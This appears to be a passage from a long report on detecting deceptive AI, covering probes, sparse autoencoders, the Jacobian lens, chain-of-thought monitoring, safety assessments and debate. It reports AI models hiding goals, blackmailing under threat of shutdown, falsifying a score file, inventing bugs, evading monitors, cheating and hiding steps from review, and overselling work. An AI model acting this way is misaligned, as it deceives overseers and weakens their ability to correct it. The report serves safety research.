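Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are real. The probe is still useful, because an answer that raises no alarm has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being deceptive. But somebody has to judge which alarms are real, and if they rely on the model's account of itself, a persuasive account could lead them to dismiss a real alarm.

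Serious misbehaviour can be even rarer than in this example. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation that repeated 54,218 of the company's internal coding tasks with its newest released model. A monitor flagged 34 cases (0.063 per cent) of behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. A probe with a 1 per cent false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 540 of those tasks.

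A second probe could reduce the reviewers' work. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 90 per cent of the answers that both flagged would be deceptive. But two probes trained on the same examples will probably share many mistakes. A single probe's alarms are also more likely to be right for a model that people already have reason to distrust. If 1 in 10 of the model's answers is deceptive, about 91 per cent of the alarms are right.

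### Searching for an unknown aim

A probe finds only what its makers trained it to find, so it may not help if nobody knows what a model is hiding. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to solve this. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild each of the model's activations from a few features in a very large set. Researchers name each feature by looking at which texts activate it. They hope that features for concepts such as deception will appear without labelled examples.

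In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped detect harmful intent in users' requests when the requests differed from the training examples. The SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes, and the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that SAEs only occasionally beat simpler methods at detecting concepts in difficult conditions. Adding SAEs to a combination of simpler methods did not consistently improve results.

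Both results are evidence against using SAEs when researchers already know what they want to detect and have examples of it. They are weaker evidence about searches for an unknown aim, which Marks and colleagues studied in 2025. As Gurnee and colleagues describe the exercise, Marks's team trained a model to believe that the reward models used in RLHF have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate or for answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to hide this aim from users. The exercise tested whether teams of auditors could discover the aim, either from the model's behaviour alone or with access to its internals.

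Gurnee and colleagues later used this model to test their own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words. They measured how a tiny change in the activations at layer ℓ would change the final layer, at the same point in the text or later, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J_ℓ. If h_ℓ is the activation and u_v is the list of numbers that the model uses to score word v at the final layer, then

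score(v) = u_v · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ),

where norm rescales the result. The words with the highest scores are those that the activation makes the model most inclined to say at some point, whether or not it ever says them.

For example, when a model has to give the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", the lens shows "spider" before the model answers 8. If researchers replace the activation pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answers 6. This change in the answer is better evidence than a probe's reading because it shows that the model was using the concept.

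In the model with the hidden aim, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words, even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the aim. Neither word appeared with an older method, the logit lens, in the model that had the aim.

Gurnee's team already knew the aim and counted those two words. An auditor who did not know it would see them listed among ordinary words such as "assistant" and "bot", and would have to decide that they mattered. The test therefore shows that the lens can pick up traces of a hidden aim, but it does not measure how often auditors would identify the aim.

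A second test raises a similar difficulty. When a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks was given ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly". But the same words had already appeared after the model trained on documents about cheating, before it trained on the tasks. Such words may therefore show that a model represents the idea of cheating without showing that it will cheat.

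### Internals in safety audits

A model's internals can help evaluators find out whether it behaves well only because it suspects a test. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 control of a company's email in a fictional scenario. The model learned that an executive who planned to shut it down that day was having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens used to read its internals showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional".

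The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The researchers then removed the activation patterns for words associated with being tested. After that, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused in the other 167, often on ethical grounds, so its suspicion that it was being tested explains only part of its good behaviour. But an evaluator who relied on the original result would have thought the model safer than it was.

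Anthropic has also applied the lens to cases from its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes one case in which the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that stored the score. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. In another case, the model failed to find a bug and decided to invent one, and the lens showed "panic" and then "fake".

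People could have caught the edited file by checking the model's actions. The lens mainly adds evidence about intent, which helps distinguish falsification from an honest mistake. These are selected cases, so they do not show how often the lens would miss a deliberate falsification or wrongly suggest one.

The method may also miss behaviour that a model has practised until it is automatic. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the patterns that the lens reads, the model identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. The model can evidently use its knowledge of Spanish without these patterns, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass them too. The lens also has no single entry for a concept that takes more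 than one word or word-part to express. Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens a useful addition to audits, but do not claim that it is sufficient for monitoring a model.

### When another model explains the activations

People cannot read millions of activations, so developers want AI systems to explain them. Some methods have a model describe an activation in ordinary sentences, which can express relationships that a list of words cannot. But Gurnee and colleagues note a greater risk that these descriptions have no basis in the activations.

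The usual scores for explanations do not remove this risk. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs built on trained language models with SAEs built on networks with random weights. In many settings, automatically generated explanations of features from the two groups scored about equally well. A random network has learned nothing, so a high score alone does not show that an explanation describes something the model learned to compute.

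A reviewer who accepts an explanation because it sounds plausible is in the same position as the engineer who accepts a patch because its description sounds thorough. The danger is greater if the explainer is a copy of the system under review. Reviewers can rely less on the explainer by testing its claims. For example, if it identifies a pattern inside the model as representing "spider", they can replace that pattern with the one for "ant" and see whether the model's answer changes.

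### Whether interpretability can be relied on

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, doubts that current approaches to interpretability or behavioural testing will ever provide highly reliable checks on superintelligent systems (*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, 2025). Methods for reading internals make errors, and researchers have no independent record of a model's thoughts to check the readings against. Failing to find deception does not prove there is none, since the deception may take a form the method cannot detect.

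Researchers can measure the share of deceptive answers that a probe catches only by testing it on answers they already know to be deceptive. If it catches 95 per cent of those, they still cannot measure how many it misses among lies that nobody has identified.

Nanda nevertheless thinks interpretability is worth investing in as one of several layers of defence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and work. His team has since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) explains that the team now prefers work it can test on practical tasks with current models.

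The case for relying more on internals is that behavioural tests cover only the situations someone thought to try. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this argument about jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. There are a huge number of possible jailbreaks, and developers learn of each one only when someone finds it. If developers could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. A method that could do the same for deception would reveal a model's willingness to deceive before a situation triggered it.

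Amodei's and Nanda's positions conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei is describing what much better interpretability would make possible, whereas Nanda is judging what current approaches are likely to achieve. The J-lens, which appeared after Nanda's post, is real progress towards Amodei's aim. Anthropic reports that Nanda replicated some of the J-lens findings on an open-weight model. But the J-lens may miss automatic behaviour, so it does not provide the reliability that Nanda thought was out of reach.

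An accurate reading may also fail to change a decision. One commenter on Nanda's post doubts that evidence from internals alone would convince other people that a model is deceptive. A company would have to delay a valuable product because of a list of words or a number from a probe, even though the product had done nothing visibly wrong.

### Monitoring the chain of thought

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because it is ordinary text, it is easier to read than activations, but a model could also learn to make it persuasive. The model writes it to help solve the task, so it is not normally addressed to a judge. But if developers reward honest-looking reasoning during training, a model may learn to write it regardless of what it then does.

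A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

OpenAI measured this by having a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. It generally did worse on Astra than on Sol when it saw only the chain of thought or everything, but it did better on Astra when it saw only the actions and outputs.

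Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it persisted in some tests. On one set of health questions, a change the evaluators made to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, which would have misled anyone who trusted it about why the model answered as it did.

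OpenAI also tested how well models could control their reasoning when given instructions such as writing it entirely in lowercase. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to shape it to mislead a monitor. When evaluators told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

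These tests measure what Astra can do when instructed, not how often it tries to evade monitoring in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide the reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text, so tasks that require a lot of written reasoning should still leave evidence. In one set of sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor that saw both reasoning and actions missed almost no sabotage. But such a monitor may raise many false alarms, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert in OpenAI's regular monitoring system.

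OpenAI released Astra partly because it behaved better than Sol in other tests. But Astra's chain of thought mentioned being in a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated coding tasks, up from 2.8 per cent for Sol. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol after tasks where either model mentioned this were excluded. That comparison can't exclude tasks where a model suspected a test but didn't write it down. As reasoning becomes shorter, evaluators may need a method like the J-lens to detect these unwritten suspicions.

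### Whether stronger models are harder to read

Evidence from Astra suggests that written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring. With its reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models, and UK AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. As a model becomes able to do more without written reasoning, a monitor can learn less from reading that reasoning. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, a commentary on the system card, predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job.

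It is less clear that capability itself is the cause. Astra's control over its reasoning and its ability to work without reasoning both grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why. The company is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it, and quite confident that changes to the network's design did not cause the increase in control.

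Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing a word. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting and extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps.

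There is not yet enough evidence to tell whether activations become easier or harder to read as models become more capable. A more capable model might represent concepts more clearly, which would make them easier to read, or it might do more of its work automatically, where the J-lens cannot detect it. Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied large models and do not know how the patterns they found change with size. Researchers also have to fit a new probe or lens to each model, so they cannot use the same one throughout, as a debate experiment can with its judge. They could instead keep the method and training examples the same across models of increasing capability, and compare how much deception each probe misses at the same false alarm rate.

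OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading the chain of thought. It has said it will not accept further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to situations outside its training.

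## Tasks that still need a judge

No proof, test, outcome or probe can yet establish that a model will keep behaving well in situations unlike those it has encountered, so someone has to judge this from evidence about other situations. The argument for moving effort away from judges depends on other methods covering the tasks that matter, so it is weaker if many important tasks also need a judge.

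### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that research tasks lie on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI describe crisp tasks as having clear evaluation criteria, with success that people can verify and right answers that experts reliably agree on. Examples include writing a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. They describe fuzzy tasks as lacking such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about them, as they often do about what a paper's results imply.

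Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost anyone can recognise a photograph of a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues focus on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A program cannot supply the reward for these tasks, and people's approval is a poor substitute.

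Research on making AI systems more capable also involves fuzzy decisions, such as which idea to pursue. But Charlie Griffin points out in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) that a good idea in that research eventually raises a benchmark score or a company's profit. Alignment research may have no equally direct measure that is safe to use.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith divides research into three kinds: work that tries to raise a number, normal science, and conceptual work that people evaluate mainly by thinking about it. He counts much of alignment research as normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating.

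*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often experts agree on one fuzzy task, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement was 53 per cent before discussion, barely above chance. It rose to 68 per cent for revised scores that the researchers were strongly confident about, and to 77 per cent for a final set of 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores.

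The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, and almost all the models did about as well as guessing. The benchmark treats the researchers' preferences as correct, so it cannot show whether the proposals they preferred would have led to good research.

### One safety assessment, claim by claim

Bowkis and colleagues consider a company that uses its current AI agents, alongside human researchers, to study its next model. Their work produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning it is not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment is favorable enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such an assessment could be badly wrong even if none of the agents tries to sabotage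 it.

Suppose the company wants to use the next model for internal research, provided that the chance of scheming is below 1 per cent. It might divide the assessment into six claims:

| Claim | Main check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The software that stores test results never lets the model change them | Proof | Whether the formal statement covers every way to change a record |
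| The model leaves the tests unaltered on 1,000 prepared coding tasks | Test | Whether the tasks offer the temptations that matter |
| It causes a serious failure in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks during a restricted trial | Outcome | Which failures are serious, and whether anyone would notice them |
| It does not represent its reports as false when it writes them | Probe | How much deception the probe misses |
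| A scheming model would probably have failed these checks | Judge | The whole claim |
| Together, the results put the chance of scheming below 1 per cent | Judge | The whole claim |

Four of the claims can be checked in ways that the model cannot influence by arguing, and those checks take most of the work. The trial alone needs about 30,000 tasks without a failure. But the checks only establish how the model behaves where it can do little harm. Bowkis and colleagues call such measurements alignment proxies, because they stand in for behaviour that nobody can safely observe. The company still has to judge what the proxies imply about how the model would behave if it had a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

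The company could try to make that judgement crisper by training a small model to scheme, running the same checks on it and counting how often they detect the scheming. The count would be crisp, but deciding whether it applies to the next model would still take a fuzzy judgement. Dividing a fuzzy task can therefore leave fuzzy parts. Bowkis and colleagues think dividing the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they don't know how often this is true in alignment research.

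The company could also limit what the model can do, an approach called control. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, describes the aim as reducing the risk that a misaligned system causes catastrophic harm or escapes human control. Such limits can bound the harm an untrusted system does, but they do not by themselves show that its advice, such as a safety assessment, is right.

### Evidence that fails together

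Even if every individual result is correct, the company can go wrong when it combines them. Suppose it starts by assuming a 20 per cent chance that the model is scheming. A model that isn't scheming always passes the coding tasks, the trial and the probe, while each of these checks misses 1 scheming model in 10. If the misses are independent, only 1 scheming model in 1,000 passes all three, and the chance that a model with three passes is scheming is

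(0.2 × 0.001) / (0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8) ≈ 0.025 per cent.

But the three checks might all miss the same models, perhaps because those models recognise a test and behave carefully. In that case 1 scheming model in 10 passes everything, and the chance is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4 per cent.

The company would deploy the model in the first case and hold it back in the second, even though each check has the same accuracy in both. To choose correctly, the company has to know how the checks' errors are related, and none of the three results shows that.

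Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and the theory is wrong, they may all be misleading. Some connections between papers are easy to spot, such as a shared interpretability technique. Others are harder to see, and a group of papers can be related even when no two of them are correlated. The connections can also change suddenly. If the next model learns to influence its own training, every paper that ruled this out becomes unreliable at once.

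The company could keep the connections manageable by basing its decision on a few key papers. It would then have to trust whoever chose the papers, and if an AI agent chose them, someone would have to check that choice too. Safety engineers have proposed drawing the connections as a network of probabilities, which makes known connections explicit but does not reveal unknown ones.

Asking several different AI models to review the evidence may help less than it seems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier research that it cites. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation r, averaging their forecasts reduces random error as much as averaging

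n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones would. Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, whereas three with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. However, a surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction, so some of the correlation may come from the questions instead of from similarities between the models.

Other studies suggest that the problem grows with capability. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were generally accurate, or if they shared a developer or a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Harder questions explained little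 of the trend. Both studies predate the current models, but if the trend has continued, AI reviewers are becoming less independent as people have more reason to rely on them.

### Why AI-written research may hide its errors better

Human research also contains errors that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI-written research, partly because developers train models on people's approval. Training discourages the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they overlook. Suppose a person's paper contains ten errors and reviewers catch eight, while a model's paper contains five and reviewers catch one. After review, the model's paper has four errors left and the person's has two, even though the model made fewer to begin with.

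AI agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer might not think to check the file's name, though they would understand the problem immediately if someone pointed it out. Models can also pick up much subtler clues about who wrote a text, so a test could reveal its purpose in ways no reviewer would consider.

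Agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and pressure to keep up may make reviewers miss more errors. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so their papers are likely to share errors. If agents start designing the metrics that other agents optimise, a flaw in one metric could affect all the research that uses it. Eventually, an alignment method for a very capable system might depend on arguments that people cannot follow at all.

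The evidence for this is still limited. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that, in his experience, AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. But he was able to notice these faults, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. Their argument is a prediction about harder work and more capable agents, which would be hard to confirm because researchers cannot count errors that nobody has found.

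### Two ways to train better judgement

Since approval is an unreliable reward for these tasks, Bowkis and colleagues see two main candidates for training agents to do them well. Developers could train agents on related tasks that are easier to check and rely on the skill to generalise to these ones, or they could use scalable oversight to improve the reward.

Some people expect training on a widening range of checkable tasks to carry over to fuzzy ones, since models already write well even though no program can verify good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is easy to supervise because readers can judge it reliably. Good writing is therefore weak evidence that a model will be good at tasks on which people's verdicts are systematically wrong.

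Developers also need to know whether the skill has carried over to the hard task. A sufficiently good theory of generalisation could predict this, but nobody has one, so developers have to evaluate the hard task. They need a reliable way to do that, which means generalisation does not remove the need for better judges.

Debate normally breaks a claim into steps that lead logically to a conclusion, but a safety assessment combines probabilities whose errors may be related. Bowkis and colleagues do not think any existing scalable oversight protocol handles this satisfactorily. Prover–estimator debate uses probabilities, but it needs a stable argument, and a safety assessment may lack the independent evidence that would guarantee one.

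Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. Developers would score these studies by how well a separate agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. People could then read a handful of papers with fewer connections between them. The score would measure how well the new studies represent the old research, but not whether the old research was right.

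### Replacing fuzzy judgements with crisp ones

In *Alignment is not solved*, a post from January 2026, Leike writes that his team has made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite focusing its scalable oversight research on them for much of 2025. But he does not think automated alignment research has to wait until this problem is solved. Researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas. Elsewhere, they could write a list of scoring criteria, let agents optimise against it and revise it until it is hard to exploit.

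One such area is training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this to AI agents as an open problem and scored each method by how much of the performance gap between the weak model and a fully trained strong one it closed. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that two people closed 23 per cent of the gap in seven days, and that the agents reached 97 per cent after five more days. However, calculating the score requires known answers, which the tasks that most need a better judge do not have.

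*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied the approach to ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to find training methods that would improve a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks. In all ten cases, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

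The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems for which the researchers had proposed any. The comparison favours the agents, since the researchers could not revise their ideas and each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But making many attempts is a real advantage, because models that are poor at choosing between research proposals can still find good methods by trying many and keeping whichever scores highest. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results.

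Chen and colleagues argue that their approach avoids the danger described by Bowkis and colleagues, because it uses benchmarks chosen in advance to determine whether a method works. This is true when choosing between methods, but people still had to decide whether the benchmarks measured the right things. When the agents optimised against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Some benchmarks also use a language model to grade answers, so their scores still depend on a judge.

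The researchers detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others hid a forbidden step from the automated review. Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and reviewed their code, so the reviewer may have shared some of the agents' blind spots.

Work like this could produce a model that passes many more tests in the company's safety assessment, but it would not show that a scheming model would have failed them. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that the team did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

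Choosing what to measure is itself a fuzzy task. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the main bottleneck in alignment research is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which of them matter. AI systems can suggest precise questions, but he thinks people still have to judge whether a question captures the original concern. In March 2026, he did not expect this to change within 18 months.

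People could also keep making the fuzzy decisions themselves. Leike says decisions based on research taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time, so automating everything else would still speed up the work enormously. He expects people to be able to understand the work of a model that is only as good at alignment research as they are.

How long a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance, however. The company might spend months on coding tasks and trials, and a day deciding whether the results justify deployment. Small judgements are also hard to separate from the rest of the work. One commenter on Leike's post points out that an agent writing research code makes dozens of them, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, which is more than anyone could practically check. Leike thinks most of these choices matter little, and expects people to keep evaluating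 the important results for some time.

That arrangement may not last. Bowkis and colleagues expect that agents will increasingly write the safety assessments too, using concepts less and less familiar to people. Human researchers would then be like a funding body reading reports from the projects it pays for, except that AI systems would have written the reports.

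## How researchers decide where effort should go

If people keep the fuzzy decisions and AI systems take over the rest, researchers still have to choose which part to improve. Moving effort away from judges makes sense only if the new work would achieve more. No experiment can settle whether it would, because nobody can run the next few years of research twice. Several researchers have published reasons for their choices, and they often disagree even when they accept the same evidence.

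### How capable a system the method has to handle

In 2023, when Jan Leike led alignment work at OpenAI, he did not understand why obfuscated arguments had changed so many people's minds. He thought there had never been good reason to expect debate or amplification to keep working indefinitely. He also didn't expect obfuscated arguments to be a serious obstacle for a while on some of the alignment research tasks he cared about most.

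He aimed to align an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person. He guessed that this would rely heavily on scalable oversight, with help from interpretability, adversarial testing and generalisation from easy tasks to hard ones. He thought the important question was whether a smart agent could get something harmful, such as malicious code, past a motivated person assisted by an equally smart AI system.

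By January 2026 Leike was at Anthropic, but his target had not changed. He wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that people don't have to align superintelligence directly. When a commenter pressed him on oversight far beyond human level, he replied that nobody yet knew how to do it and that the automated researcher would have to work it out.

Similarly, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that debate or amplification can oversee arbitrarily powerful models, but he is reasonably optimistic that such methods can help people oversee somewhat smarter ones. He would most like to see work that assumes the AI system is trying to subvert its overseers, work on reward hacking that people would normally miss, and work that improves AI systems' output on hard-to-check subjects such as philosophy and strategy.

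Someone who replied to Greenblatt's note has a more ambitious goal. They also doubt that people can keep using weaker oversight to build stronger oversight, and they prefer methods that draw on what the strong model knows, which might work even for models far beyond human ability. They think some form of debate could work at that level too, but only with substantial new ideas.

Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented prover–estimator debate and was chief scientist at UK AISI until 2026, worries most about models too capable for people to supervise reliably. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that obfuscated arguments threaten every scalable oversight method in that range, and that there is no good solution yet. His view is compatible with Leike's, since Leike never claimed that the methods would work there. But Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, which would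 leave little time for an automated researcher to solve the problem first.

Researchers also differ over how far good behaviour generalises. Irving recalls disagreeing with Dario Amodei about this in 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew. Irving's doubts come partly from a later project at DeepMind, where a model that had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions readily wrote racist poems once the team had trained it on poetry. He concedes that today's models generalise better than that one did, but he would not rely on this generalisation for systems more capable than people.

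### Whether to repair debate or replace it

UK AISI chose to repair debate. In May 2025 its alignment team published an agenda that started with debate and aimed at asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will produce a system with some stated property, such as honesty, if it has enough good human data, training time and network capacity. Such a guarantee is a middle option between experiments on current models, which the team thought might give too little assurance about later ones, and full formal verification, which it thought might be too hard to achieve.

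The team listed what such a guarantee would need and treated each gap as a problem for specialists, assigning obfuscated arguments to complexity theory and the judge's systematic errors to protocol design. The team estimated that the problems already known could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists. Outsiders can start work on a well-defined problem without first learning the whole field. This is an advantage of repairing debate that has little to do with whether debate will succeed.

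Some of this work would be useful even if debate failed. One commenter on the agenda did not expect debate to work but still thought many of its subproblems were worth solving. The person who replied agreed that some of the results should not depend on debate. For example, a researcher who studies whether training reaches the best strategy in a game is also learning about methods that have no judge.

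UK AISI planned to combine debate's guarantees with tests of models' behaviour and evidence from their internals, rather than rely on debate alone. The guarantees would normally allow a small failure rate, and standard theory treats those failures as random. If a system gives 1 wrong answer in 10,000 at random, few of the errors will matter. But an advanced system might choose where to fail, and give its one wrong answer when asked whether it is safe to deploy.

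In 2021, Paul Christiano turned from debate and amplification to eliciting latent knowledge, a year after he and Beth Barnes reported the problem of obfuscated arguments. Eliciting latent knowledge does not require a model to argue for what it knows.

In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Barnes mentions Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without ever seeing a translated text. Such a model may know what a sentence means but have no compact argument that would convince someone who doesn't speak the language. A better debate protocol would not supply that argument, which helps explain the appeal of methods that read the model's knowledge directly and so don't need one.

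Christiano's worst-case standard also favours replacing debate, since obfuscated arguments are enough to rule it out. But the alternatives have great difficulty meeting the same standard, which also rules out every simple way of training a reporter that he and his colleagues considered. Replacing debate on these grounds means giving up a method with a known flaw to search for one that meets the standard, even though such a method may not exist.

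Google DeepMind's researchers evaluate debate by comparing it with what developers would otherwise use. In August 2026, they called it a positive update that an opponent had delayed judge hacking in their experiment. This result is a good reason to add an opponent to a training run that already uses a judge, but a weaker reason to expect debate to work on fuzzy tasks, since the experiment covered only mathematics.

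Whether repair seems worthwhile can also depend on what someone thinks of RLHF. In an online exchange about debate and similar methods, a critic described them as RLHF with extra steps. The critic thought RLHF only makes bad behaviour less likely, without giving a model any concern for people's intentions, so better judgements would not help much. The defender replied that RLHF does work on current models. If so, the main problem is that people will soon be unable to judge the outputs, which debate is meant to address.

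### How much of the work is fuzzy

In AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike divided an automated alignment researcher's tasks into two groups. The first is ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as running experiments and looking at the results. The second is everything else alignment requires, such as deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight. Companies would automate the first group anyway, because the same engineering makes their products more capable. A safety researcher may therefore add more by working on the second group, even if those tasks take up less time.

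Leike now thinks that fuzzy decisions take up very little of his team's time. But in replies to comments on *Alignment is not solved*, he calls models' performance on fuzzy tasks one of the biggest weak points in the plan, and says he would love more people to work on it. His team does not know why its scalable oversight methods made so little progress on fuzzy tasks. Its best guess is that reasoning does not help with the fuzzy tasks for which it has known answers, so a method that helps people reason about them makes little difference. If that is right, the methods fell short partly because of the tasks available for testing, and debate might do better on questions where reasoning matters.

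In 2026, Anthropic chose a type of alignment research to automate, partly on the basis of how easily progress could be measured. Public benchmarks already exist for failures such as deception and jailbreaks, whereas success at scalable oversight or eliciting latent knowledge is hard to measure. Anthropic also thought a shortage of researchers' time was holding back progress on failures like deception and jailbreaks. These are sensible reasons for a first project, but if every team followed them, the tasks that are hardest to measure would get the least attention, however important they were.

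In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith proposes automating checkable research first, including work to test and improve scalable oversight and interpretability. This research would also help with fuzzy work, but only if it advances quickly enough and its results carry over.

Others doubt that AI systems are ready for either job. Boaz Barak's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that current alignment is not good enough to leave the remaining problems to an automated researcher, since models are still dishonest at times and still hack their rewards. Greenblatt reached a similar conclusion in an April 2026 Redwood Research post on how often AI systems oversell their work. Irving adds that people are a source of error too. Many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, and the human judges will want to believe that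 a new safety scheme works.

### What counts as success

In her 2021 interview with AXRP, Barnes described the goal as an overseer that knows everything the model knows. An experiment in which debate raises a judge's accuracy from 60 to 65 per cent fails by that standard, even if the gain is real and the experiment is a success by the usual standard of experimental research.

In 2025 Barnes asked researchers to use well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and to test whether a method gets the right answer with very high reliability instead of whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. She pointed out that testing for a small margin takes many examples, which forces researchers to keep each one inexpensive and shallow.

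An experiment needs about 1,500 verdicts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60 to 65 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a rise from 60 to 95 per cent takes fewer than 30. With the same budget, an experiment looking for the larger rise could spend fifty times as much on each verdict, enough for judges to study a question for hours. But so few verdicts cannot rule out rare errors, so the true accuracy would still be uncertain.

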